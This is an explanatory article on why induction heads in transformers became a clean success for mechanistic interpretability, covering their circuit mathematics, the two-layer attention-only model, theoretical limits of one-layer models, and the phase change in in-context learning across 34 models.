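# Why induction heads became a clean interpretability success

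## Attention heads, in-context learning and what it means to understand a circuit

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When a word or word fragment repeats in a text, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to produce whatever followed it. Engineers specify how the network learns, but they don't design induction heads, which emerge during training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They have since become the standard example of success in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations trained networks perform. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study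 in three chapters. Researchers have not found such simple descriptions for most other specialised components, and the reason induction heads were easier to understand is less obvious than it seems.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The name Ralph with a space in front may be one token, while the same name directly after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

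Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. Researchers average the loss over many texts. Small differences in this average matter, since a fall of 0.1 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.1 at a typical position.

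Inside the model, each position has a running vector, the residual stream. It is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and of tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, a fixed list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. Every layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After L layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

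h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), over layers k = 1 to L

Here h_0 is the embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. Because the layers' outputs are added together, researchers can split a logit into the contributions of single components, setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. They can also multiply the matrix an early component uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later one uses to read from it, to measure how strongly the first feeds the second, however many layers lie between them.

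### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention layers are the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads (twelve in the small Anthropic models), which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

A head at position i multiplies the vector there, x_i, by a matrix W_Q to obtain a query. It multiplies the vector x_j at position i and at each earlier position by a matrix W_K to obtain keys. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that position, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. To say that a head "attends to" or "looks at" a token means only that the token's weight is large. In a separate computation the head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to obtain a value, averages the values according to the attention weights, and multiplies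 the average by a matrix W_O before adding it to the stream. The four matrices matter only in pairs, so one can write the whole operation with two:

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

(The first line leaves out a constant scaling factor.) W_QK settles where the head looks, and W_OV settles what it copies from there.

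Because a head chooses where to look separately from what it copies, it can make mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Where it looks depends on "keep" and the current word, but what it copies depends on "keep" alone, so it cannot match the third word to the second. The same separation makes heads easy to study. A researcher can record the attention weights on a text, hold them fixed and run the model again. In a model with only attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens (layer normalisation aside), which is simple to analyse.

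MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers prevent this. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then passes each neuron's value through a curved function (GeLU, in the Anthropic models) and projects the result back into the stream. Because the function is curved, one can't multiply matrices straight through the layer and has to work out what the individual neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues had little success with that in 2021, so they studied models without MLP layers. They acknowledged that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that many heads interact with them, so less than the remaining third can be read this way.

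Individual neurons now look easier to interpret than they once did. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2021 Anthropic paper, doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, put the share near 90%, but the jump from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*. Knowing a neuron's main meaning is also not enough to understand the computation it takes part in.

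### The induction rule

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the rule that induction heads follow as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the logit of "sat". Once "sat" is added, the head favours "on" in the same way, so it can repeat the whole sentence. The induction head relies on an earlier head, the previous-token head, which records at each position the token just before it.

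The rule holds for any tokens A and B. Models also learn specific word pairs from their training data, such as "Barack" and "Obama", but an induction head draws its pairs from the current text, so it should work even on gibberish. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it shows both prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token) and copying (its output raises the logit of the token it attends to). Real heads have both properties to varying degrees, and a clear group of them scores far above chance.

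### Two meanings of in-context learning

Much of the fame of induction heads comes from a claim about in-context learning, which refers to what a model gains from the text in its context without any change to its weights. The term has two meanings that are important to distinguish.

The more popular meaning of in-context learning concerns tasks. A user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, say English words with their French translations, and the model continues the series correctly. The natural measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right after seeing a few examples. The other meaning concerns prediction in general. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens early in it, so the loss falls along the text. Olsson and colleagues adopt this second meaning because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they admit that for the same reason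 it does not isolate any particular behaviour. Their "in-context learning score" measures how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. "Token-loss difference" is a safer name because it describes what is measured. By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, so the difference leaves out the easiest gains in prediction.

A model can get better at predicting text as the context grows without learning a task from examples. The second chapter of a novel, for instance, is easier to predict than the first because the names and places have already come up. Conversely, a list of five translated words may contain no repeated word and still show a model what to do with the sixth. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared kinds of head in 12 language models by ablation, which means removing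 a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what depends on it. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning may therefore be true of the falling loss but false, or much less true, of few-shot tasks.

### What "understanding a circuit" can mean

A circuit is a set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. People who say they understand a circuit may mean at least five different things, and an explanation can succeed in one of these senses but fail in another.

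Researchers studying a circuit may have a stated rule for what it does, such as [A][B] … [A] → [B], and may also have located the parts that carry it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where" of an explanation and require both. The rule alone would describe a ten-line search program as well as it describes a transformer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the intermediate steps of the explanation should match the network's own activations, layer by layer. Even a match can mislead, because a network may contain information that plays no part in its behaviour. For example, recovering the previous token's identity from the residual stream does not show that a later head uses it.

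In a third sense, understanding a circuit means explaining it from the weights, without running the model. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a programmer recognising an algorithm in source code. They could do it for induction heads in some small attention-only models, where the weights yielded a short rule, but not in models with MLP layers. Reading the weights does not always produce a rule that anyone can state. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model can be turned into tables that list, for each pair of tokens, how strongly a head attends from one to the other, or how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. The tables leave nothing unexplained about how the model computes, but a single table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a large database: one knows exactly what a query does, but there are far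 too many entries to keep in mind.

The fourth sense is a causal test. If ablating a head makes the behaviour disappear, the head matters, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that what the head does is a further question. They draw a parallel with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region stops song at once, while permanently damaging it disrupts song only for a while. The immediate effect therefore overstates what the region itself contributes. In networks, ablation can instead understate a head's normal contribution, because later components partly compensate for the loss. Showing that one head depends on another requires intervening on the connection between them, since studying each head's role separately doesn't establish the dependence.

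Stricter causal tests check whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour (faithfulness), whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same parts (completeness), and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts (minimality). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that these criteria conflict and that a circuit cannot always meet all three. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

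The last test is whether the account correctly predicts what the circuit will do on text unlike any used to find it. This partly guards against a problem that Méloux and colleagues found. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR ("one or the other but not both") and enumerated candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, a single circuit admitted several interpretations, and two different algorithms both passed the causal tests perfectly. So passing the standard tests does not show that an explanation is the only one. However, XOR on two inputs has only four cases, which leaves more room for rival explanations than a rule that has to hold for any pair out of 50,000 tokens.

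### Six candidate explanations

Induction heads in small models are well understood in all five senses, and at least six features of the case might explain why, though these are hypotheses. All six were present in the original discovery, so we cannot tell from it which ones mattered, and some may have helped researchers notice the circuit without making it easier to understand. There is also a selection effect, since circuits that nobody can read seldom become famous. Separating the effects of the six features requires studying circuits that have some of them and lack others.

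1. The rule fits in one sentence. A researcher can guess it from a few attention patterns and then derive what should happen on any text.
2. The circuit consists of two heads, which leaves one connection to verify. Ten heads would have 45 possible pairings.
3. The heads appear suddenly in training, during a short stretch known as the phase change, so one can compare the model just before with the model just after.
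4. Their arrival has a visible effect on the loss. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, would be microscopic on a loss curve. A bump in the curve gives people a reason to go looking for its cause.
5. The model was simple enough to read: two layers, attention only. On this view the credit belongs partly to the choice of model, and the same circuit might be opaque elsewhere.
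6. There was a test input on which no other mechanism would do. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, grammar and memorised word pairs are useless, and a head that merely attends to plausible next words gains nothing. Elhage and colleagues thought it probably the hardest test one could set. It is also a very strange text, and a head that copies perfectly on it may be doing something else as well on ordinary prose.

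## The two-layer model in which induction heads were found

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers, twelve heads in each and no MLP layers. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, each head works with 64 dimensions, and the model can take in 2,048 tokens. They first studied simpler models. A transformer with no layers turns the current token's embedding straight into logits, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which. A single attention layer lets the model also use earlier tokens, and most of its heads use them for copying. By the researchers' measure, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model raised the probability of the tokens they attended to.

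These heads copy crudely, however. A one-layer head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training data. It can't check what followed the current token last time. One special case comes close to induction. When "Ralph" splits into two tokens, some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and predict "alph". But the model has to learn in training that "R" and " Ralph" go together, so this doesn't work for two tokens it has never seen side by side.

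### Why one layer is not enough

In the text A B C A, induction should predict B next. To do this, a head at the last A would have to give B's position a high attention score. In the first layer, the vector at B's position contains only the embedding of B, so the score can depend only on the two tokens and their positions. The head should attend to B because an A comes just before it, but B's vector does not contain that fact. The core intuition behind the circuit, according to Neel Nanda's online reference work *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is that attention compares pairs of positions, and at the start of the model each position has information only about itself.

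The softmax does not help, because it makes the weight on B depend on which other tokens are present but not on their order. Without positional information, a one-layer head gives the same output for A B C A as for A C B A, although the right answers are B and C. Positional information can distinguish the two sequences only by favouring certain positions, such as two tokens back, and the earlier A might be anywhere. The head could find the first A, since it is the same token, but copying from it would not help. Information in these models only moves forward, so the vector at the first A contains nothing about the token after it.

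Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, m embedding dimensions and p bits of numerical precision solves the task for texts of length n. Then

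h · m · p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This is true even with an alphabet of only three symbols. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows with the logarithm of n, provided the alphabet has no more than n symbols. The one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

The proof uses a puzzle from communication theory. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i. Bob must work out Alice's ith bit from a single message she sends him. Since Alice doesn't know i, the message has to be at least k bits long. The two then write a text together, with Alice's bits in every second position. Bob puts a question mark in front of bit i, a zero in front of every other bit, and another question mark at the end. The token that followed the earlier question mark is bit i,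 so a transformer that can do induction solves the puzzle.

A head's output at the last position is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums over positions. In a one-layer model, each term in these sums belongs to Alice or to Bob. Alice can add up her terms and send the totals in roughly m · p bits per head, and Bob can add his terms and finish the calculation. All the heads together need about h · m · p bits, which must be at least k = (n − 1)/2, up to a constant factor. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer mixes Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer computes its sums.

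This result is about growth and does not by itself explain why Anthropic's one-layer models had no induction heads. With twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, h · m · p is about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens of context. But Sanford and colleagues' definition allows a one-layer model to use any function to turn its final vector into an answer. A large enough model could average the whole text into one huge vector, with a separate slot for each position, and leave the lookup to that function. An attention-only model has only a matrix at the end, so it cannot do this. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments by Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

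*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, are enough for the task. The task therefore needs only two of the 24 heads in Elhage and colleagues' model.

### How two heads do it

The missing ingredient at B's position is the previous-token head's record that an A came just before. (Olsson and colleagues later tried supplying the ingredient directly, by blending each key with the key before it.)

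A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can influence any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it copies, making the two heads behave like one head that moves information in two hops. Induction, in its simplest form, needs only K-composition.

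The derivation takes a few lines. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and suppose a first-layer head puts all of its attention on the position just before. Write P for that head's W_OV matrix. Leaving out the other first-layer heads, the residual stream at position j is then

x_j = e_j + P e_{j−1}

The second-layer head compares the current position i with each position j by computing x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Substituting the sum above for both vectors gives four terms:

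score_ij = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK P e_{j−1} + (P e_{i−1})ᵀ W_QK e_j + (P e_{i−1})ᵀ W_QK P e_{j−1}

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, the only comparison a one-layer model can make. The second term comes from K-composition and makes induction possible by comparing the current token with the token *before* j. The third term comes from Q-composition, and the last from Q- and K-composition together.

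Elhage and colleagues write the second term as Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W. The first slot describes how information moves between positions on the query side. It doesn't move at all, hence Id, the identity. The second slot describes the key side, where A_prev, the attention pattern of the previous-token head, shifts everything forward by one. The last slot contains the matrix that compares the two. Expressed in tokens, with W_E as the embedding matrix, it is

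W = W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E

W has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the score for position j when the row's token is the current token and the column's token comes just before j. For induction, the diagonal entries should be large, so that j scores highly when the token before it is the same as the current token.

After the head attends to B, it must raise B's logit. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E describes this step, where W_OV now belongs to the induction head and W_U converts the final vector into logits. The product is a copying matrix if each token mainly raises its own logit. The account therefore requires two enormous matrices, one for matching and one for copying, to roughly resemble the identity matrix. Neither can equal it exactly because the head has only 64 dimensions, so tokens with similar embeddings partly match and partly promote each other.

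The key at B's position encodes the previous token, A, while the value encodes B itself. If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, so the induction heads attend by default to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

### The circuit on four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the residual stream stores each as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's own slot and 0 elsewhere. Three more slots hold the predecessor that the previous-token head has written. A match between the current token and a stored predecessor scores 5, and everything else scores 0. On the text A B C A, the head at the last position computes the following:

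| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. If the copying matrix multiplies its input by 5, B's logit rises by about 4.9 and the logits of A and C rise by less than 0.1 each. If all the logits were equal before this, the model gives B a probability of about 98%.

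A score of 5 would not be enough in a long text. With 2,047 other positions, the matching position would get a weight of only 0.07, and it would need a score of about 11.5 to bring the weight back to 0.98. The required score grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so length is not much of an obstacle.

The circuit also gives the latest match no extra weight. In A B A C A, both B and C follow an A, and each gets a weight of 0.495. In the strict task in Sanford and colleagues' theorem, the correct answer would be C. Nanda's glossary reports that real induction heads typically spread their attention over the tokens that followed each earlier copy, and does not treat this as a flaw. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand for given tasks, lists several variants of the induction rule and notes that each needs a slightly different solution.

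The toy example also shows why the attention pattern alone is misleading. In a plot of the weights, the last A attends to B because of the first A, but the first A itself gets almost no weight. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based methods, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change, could miss the first A as well. When an attention weight is close to 1, the softmax is saturated and barely responds. In the example, the sensitivity of the weight to its own score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, against a maximum of 0.25. A researcher who relied on either method would see which token the induction head attends to but not how the head locates it.

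### Checking the account against the trained model

The derivation shows what a two-layer model could do. To find out what their trained model actually did, Elhage and colleagues first measured which first-layer heads fed which second-layer heads. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is large if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. Since even unrelated matrices overlap a little, the researchers subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

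One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. Its output fed into the keys of several second-layer heads. The original diagram showed no other significant composition between heads, so most of the model looked like a large one-layer model, and only a few heads needed a new explanation.

The behavior of those heads was fairly easy to guess. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where names such as "Dursley" split into several tokens, they often attended to an earlier instance of the token that was about to come. The researchers acknowledged that a famous paragraph is poor evidence, so they also ran the model on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, which is strong evidence that they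 follow this rule.

Testing heads on repeated random sequences gives much weaker evidence about how they follow the induction rule than about whether they follow it. In a short random sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, hardly any token occurs twice within one repetition. A head that matches only the current token will therefore attend to the same place as a head that matches the last three tokens. Any other circuit that finds the token after the earlier copy would also pass the test.

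Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism in the weights by testing whether the matching matrix and the copying matrix resemble the identity. The matrices are too large to inspect entry by entry, so they summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a copying matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that a mixture of tokens, perhaps all the plural nouns, raises the logits of that same mixture. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. When they plotted the heads by how positive the eigenvalues of each head's two matrices were, all of the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

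They considered the objection that this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their large K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term again. The objection does not seem very damaging, because the theory predicted the result and that prediction could have failed. The selection measured only the size of the connection, and a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues, which would have made the head avoid matching tokens. The selection also did not favour heads whose copying matrices have positive eigenvalues.

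Positive eigenvalues still don't prove that a matrix copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

[ −1  2 ]
[ −3  4 ]

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet the top left entry is −1, so attending to the first token *lowers* that token's own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this, and also looked at the diagonal itself and at how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These measures agreed with the eigenvalues, but they were not sure that any of them captured what copying means. In somewhat larger models they had seen heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not the copying of tokens.

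The researchers also tested how much V-composition contributed. It combines each first-layer head with each second-layer head, which makes 144 pairs in this model, so the total effect could be important even if each pair's was negligible. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern. They then ran it again with these patterns fixed, saving the heads' outputs but keeping them out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to logits. In the next run they added the saved outputs back, so that each head contributed but no head's output passed through another head. They compared the loss between runs to measure how much each kind of path helped. Paths through two heads made little difference, and among the single heads, those in the second layer were most worth studying.

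This justifies reading off what each head copies without considering chains of copying, but it does not test the induction circuit itself. The saved attention patterns already include the previous-token head's effect on the keys, so the link between the two heads stays intact in every run. In 2021 the evidence for that link was the weights and the fact that the heads behaved as the weights implied. Lawrence Chan and colleagues later tested the account more directly by replacing parts of the computation according to the explanation and measuring how much of the performance remained.

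### A bug that hid some of the circuit

After publication, the team discovered that its diagram of which heads feed which was wrong because of a bug in a software library for multiplying large matrices. For two matrices M and N, the products MN and NM have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a program can calculate these from whichever product takes less computation. The library also did this for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between MN and NM. For instance, if the only nonzero entry in M is a 1 in the top right corner and the only nonzero entry in N is a 1 in the top left corner, MN has norm 0 and NM has norm 1.

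The faulty formula happened to measure how much the induction head builds its queries from the same directions that the earlier head writes to. An induction head should do this with a previous-token head, because it has to compare the current token with the stored one. The measure therefore responded strongly to the connection the researchers were looking for and filtered out the others. The team had chosen this model because it looked like the simplest case of composition they could find, and part of that apparent simplicity came from the bug.

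The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, as strong as before. But two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had described the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and noted that other two-layer models develop a head that attends further back, presumably so that some heads can match more than one token. The correction therefore did not refute their account, but it showed that the example was less minimal than they had thought.

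The blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* shows what such an extra head can do in another two-layer attention-only model, from Nanda's software library TransformerLens. The test text has the form A X B … C X D … A X. A circuit that matches only the current token should predict B and D equally, since both have followed X. A circuit that can also match the token before it should predict B more strongly, because the final X follows A. The post then lengthens the two passages by adding shared tokens in the middle, so the circuit has to look further and further back to tell them apart.

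| Length of each passage | Probability of B (correct) | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 tokens | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 4 tokens | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 tokens | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 6 tokens | 4.7% | 4.9% |

A two-token passage has no middle tokens, so ordinary induction is enough. For passages of three to five tokens, the model does better than the two-head account allows, but its advantage shrinks steadily with length and is gone at six. This fits well with the first layer, which has a previous-token head and a second head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens. The author also replaced the activations of single heads with those from a version of the text that had a different answer. Both first-layer heads mattered for three-token passages, and the second mattered most for passages of four and five. That second head seems to store its tokens as an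 unordered blend, although the post's one test of this is inconclusive.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent induction heads that match the last k tokens, for any k. Earlier work had given a three-layer construction or suggested that shallow models need more heads as k grows.

In the model that made induction heads famous, two of them also relied on a third head, which weakens the idea that induction heads were readable because the circuit consists of exactly two heads. It probably mattered more that the third head works in the same way as the previous-token head. It writes information about nearby tokens into the residual stream, and the induction head matches on it. The researchers could therefore add the missing connection without changing their explanation of the other connections.

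### What the choice of model contributed

The model was easy to interpret partly because it had no MLP layers. Without them, the matching matrix W describes the whole connection between the two heads, apart from layer normalisation. In a standard transformer, the same matrix would describe only the direct route from one head to the other and would leave out anything that the MLP layer in between changed or added.

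The other, less obvious feature is how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position, the positional embedding, to the residual stream at the start, where any head can read it and copy it elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues' models add the position signal only when a head computes its queries and keys. The signal never enters the values or the residual stream, so heads can use position to determine where they attend but cannot copy it from one place to another.

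Another way to do induction is called pointer arithmetic. In the text A B C A, a first-layer head at position 4 attends to the earlier A at position 1 and copies its positional embedding, in effect the number 1, instead of the token. A second-layer head adds one and attends to position 2, which holds B. Adding one is easy if the embeddings consist of sine and cosine waves, because moving one step along such a wave is a rotation, which a matrix can perform. The first head supplies the second head's query, so the circuit uses Q-composition. The first head matches duplicates of the current token, and the circuit has no previous-token head.

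Both circuits produce the same attention pattern in the second layer and the same prediction, on random tokens as well as ordinary text, so researchers have to examine the weights or intervene on the first layer to tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues saw evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. In a model that allows both circuits, an induction head might use either one or a mixture, and researchers would have to disentangle them before writing down a derivation like the one above. This wasn't necessary in the two-layer model because it doesn't allow both.

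Nanda mentions a possible loophole, which is that a transformer can in theory work out absolute positions for itself, because a head at an early position has fewer tokens to look at than a head at a late one. But that calculation would take up one attention layer, and pointer arithmetic needs two more, so a two-layer model seems to have too few layers. Nanda also reports that induction heads form less easily in models with learned positional embeddings, such as GPT-2, and guesses that this is because two possible circuits compete, which weakens the training signal for each.

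Elhage and colleagues report that large models with MLP layers also form many induction heads, and that K-composition with a previous-token head is again the basic building block. The induction head is therefore not an artefact of an unusual model, but the small model let the team derive the circuit from the weights and check it. Olsson and colleagues, largely the same team, wrote a few months later that the 2021 paper had been "a bit vague" about what an induction head is. It had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had given the name to heads in that cluster. The vagueness did little harm in the two-layer model, because the behaviour and the mechanism could both be examined in the same heads. The eigenvalue tests became much more complicated in larger models, so the team defined induction heads by behaviour alone.

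## The jump in in-context learning across 34 models

Studying the two-layer model showed how induction heads work but not how much they contribute to a model's predictions. The models people use are also much larger and have MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, defined as a fall in loss at later tokens in the context, in transformers of any size. They gave six arguments of very unequal strength and described the evidence as "preliminary and indirect".

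The paper became famous because it tied a small circuit to an event in a model's overall loss. As far as the researchers knew, it was the first mechanistic explanation of a sudden change during a neural network's training.

### The models and the two measurements

The 34 models include twelve small ones with one to six layers, half of them attention-only and half with MLP layers. Six full-scale models range from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The rest are small models trained only on books, models with a modified attention mechanism, and unmodified controls for comparison with the modified models.

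The team trained the small models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, which gave 200 per model. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, because the team saved one each time the number of steps doubled. The team trained each model once and used the same texts in the same order for all models that shared a dataset.

To measure in-context learning, the researchers ran every snapshot on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. If L(i) is the average loss at the ith token, the token-loss difference is

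D = L(50) − L(500)

Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their "in-context learning score" becomes more negative as a model improves. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the name "token-loss difference". The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

The other main measurement is the prefix-matching score, which identifies induction heads. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens induction would pick out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the simpler case in which a sequence of n tokens occurs twice in a row:

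score = (1/n) Σ A_{i, i−n+1}, over positions i = n + 1 to 2n

A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, as before. The earlier copy of the current token is at position i − n, so the token that followed it is at i − n + 1. With n = 50, a perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

This score measures only where a head attends, so a separate one measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the eigenvalue measures that the team calculated from the weights. That agreement is the main reason to trust the scores in larger models, where the team could not analyze the weights this way. The scores separated heads less sharply in the full-scale models than in the small ones. A few heads in models with more than 16 layers matched prefixes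 well but *lowered* the logit of the token they attended to.

### What changes early in training

At first the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats. It rises to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stays there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change. The paper's detailed description of the small models puts their change somewhat earlier, at 1–3 billion tokens. For the large models, the window covers perhaps 1–2% of training.

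The researchers also plotted how quickly the loss falls from one position in the text to the next. Before the change, the loss mostly stops falling around the 50th token, so a longer text hardly helps the model. Afterwards, the loss keeps falling well beyond that point.

Induction heads form in the same window. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads rise abruptly, while most heads' scores stay low. The training loss, averaged over all positions, shows a small bump. A loss curve normally flattens steadily, but here it steepens for a while before flattening again. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where this happens. In the small models, the loss also first diverges from that of a one-layer model at this bump.

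They also checked whether the models' predictions changed in kind. For each snapshot, they listed the losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists varied most. A model's training, plotted along those directions, forms a path that turns sharply during the same window.

One-layer models form no induction heads, their token-loss difference remains small, and their loss curve has no bump. This is expected if induction heads cause the change in deeper models, since an ordinary one-layer attention-only model cannot do induction. It is weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

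The bump in the loss led researchers to see that the circuit was important. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah of Anthropic first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, thought to look at which aspects of the per-token loss changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning. Researchers had learned how the circuit works from the weights, not from the bump.

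### Better at "Dursley", worse at "Potter"

An average loss does not show which predictions changed, so the team compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. The model had become better at predicting repeated sequences of tokens. For example, "The Dursleys" splits into four tokens, and the loss on the last one, "leys", dropped sharply.

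Some predictions became worse during the phase change. Both earlier instances of "Mrs" in the passage are followed by "Dursley", so when "Mrs Potter" first appears, an induction head promotes the "D" of "Dursley", which raises the loss on the correct token.

Induction would make the model better at predicting repeated names and worse at predicting what follows a repeated token when the next token differs from before. The second effect is better evidence of induction. Many kinds of progress would make a repeated name easier to predict, including a better grasp of who the characters are, but it is much harder to think of another kind that would make the model worse in exactly those cases where a repeated token is followed by a different one.

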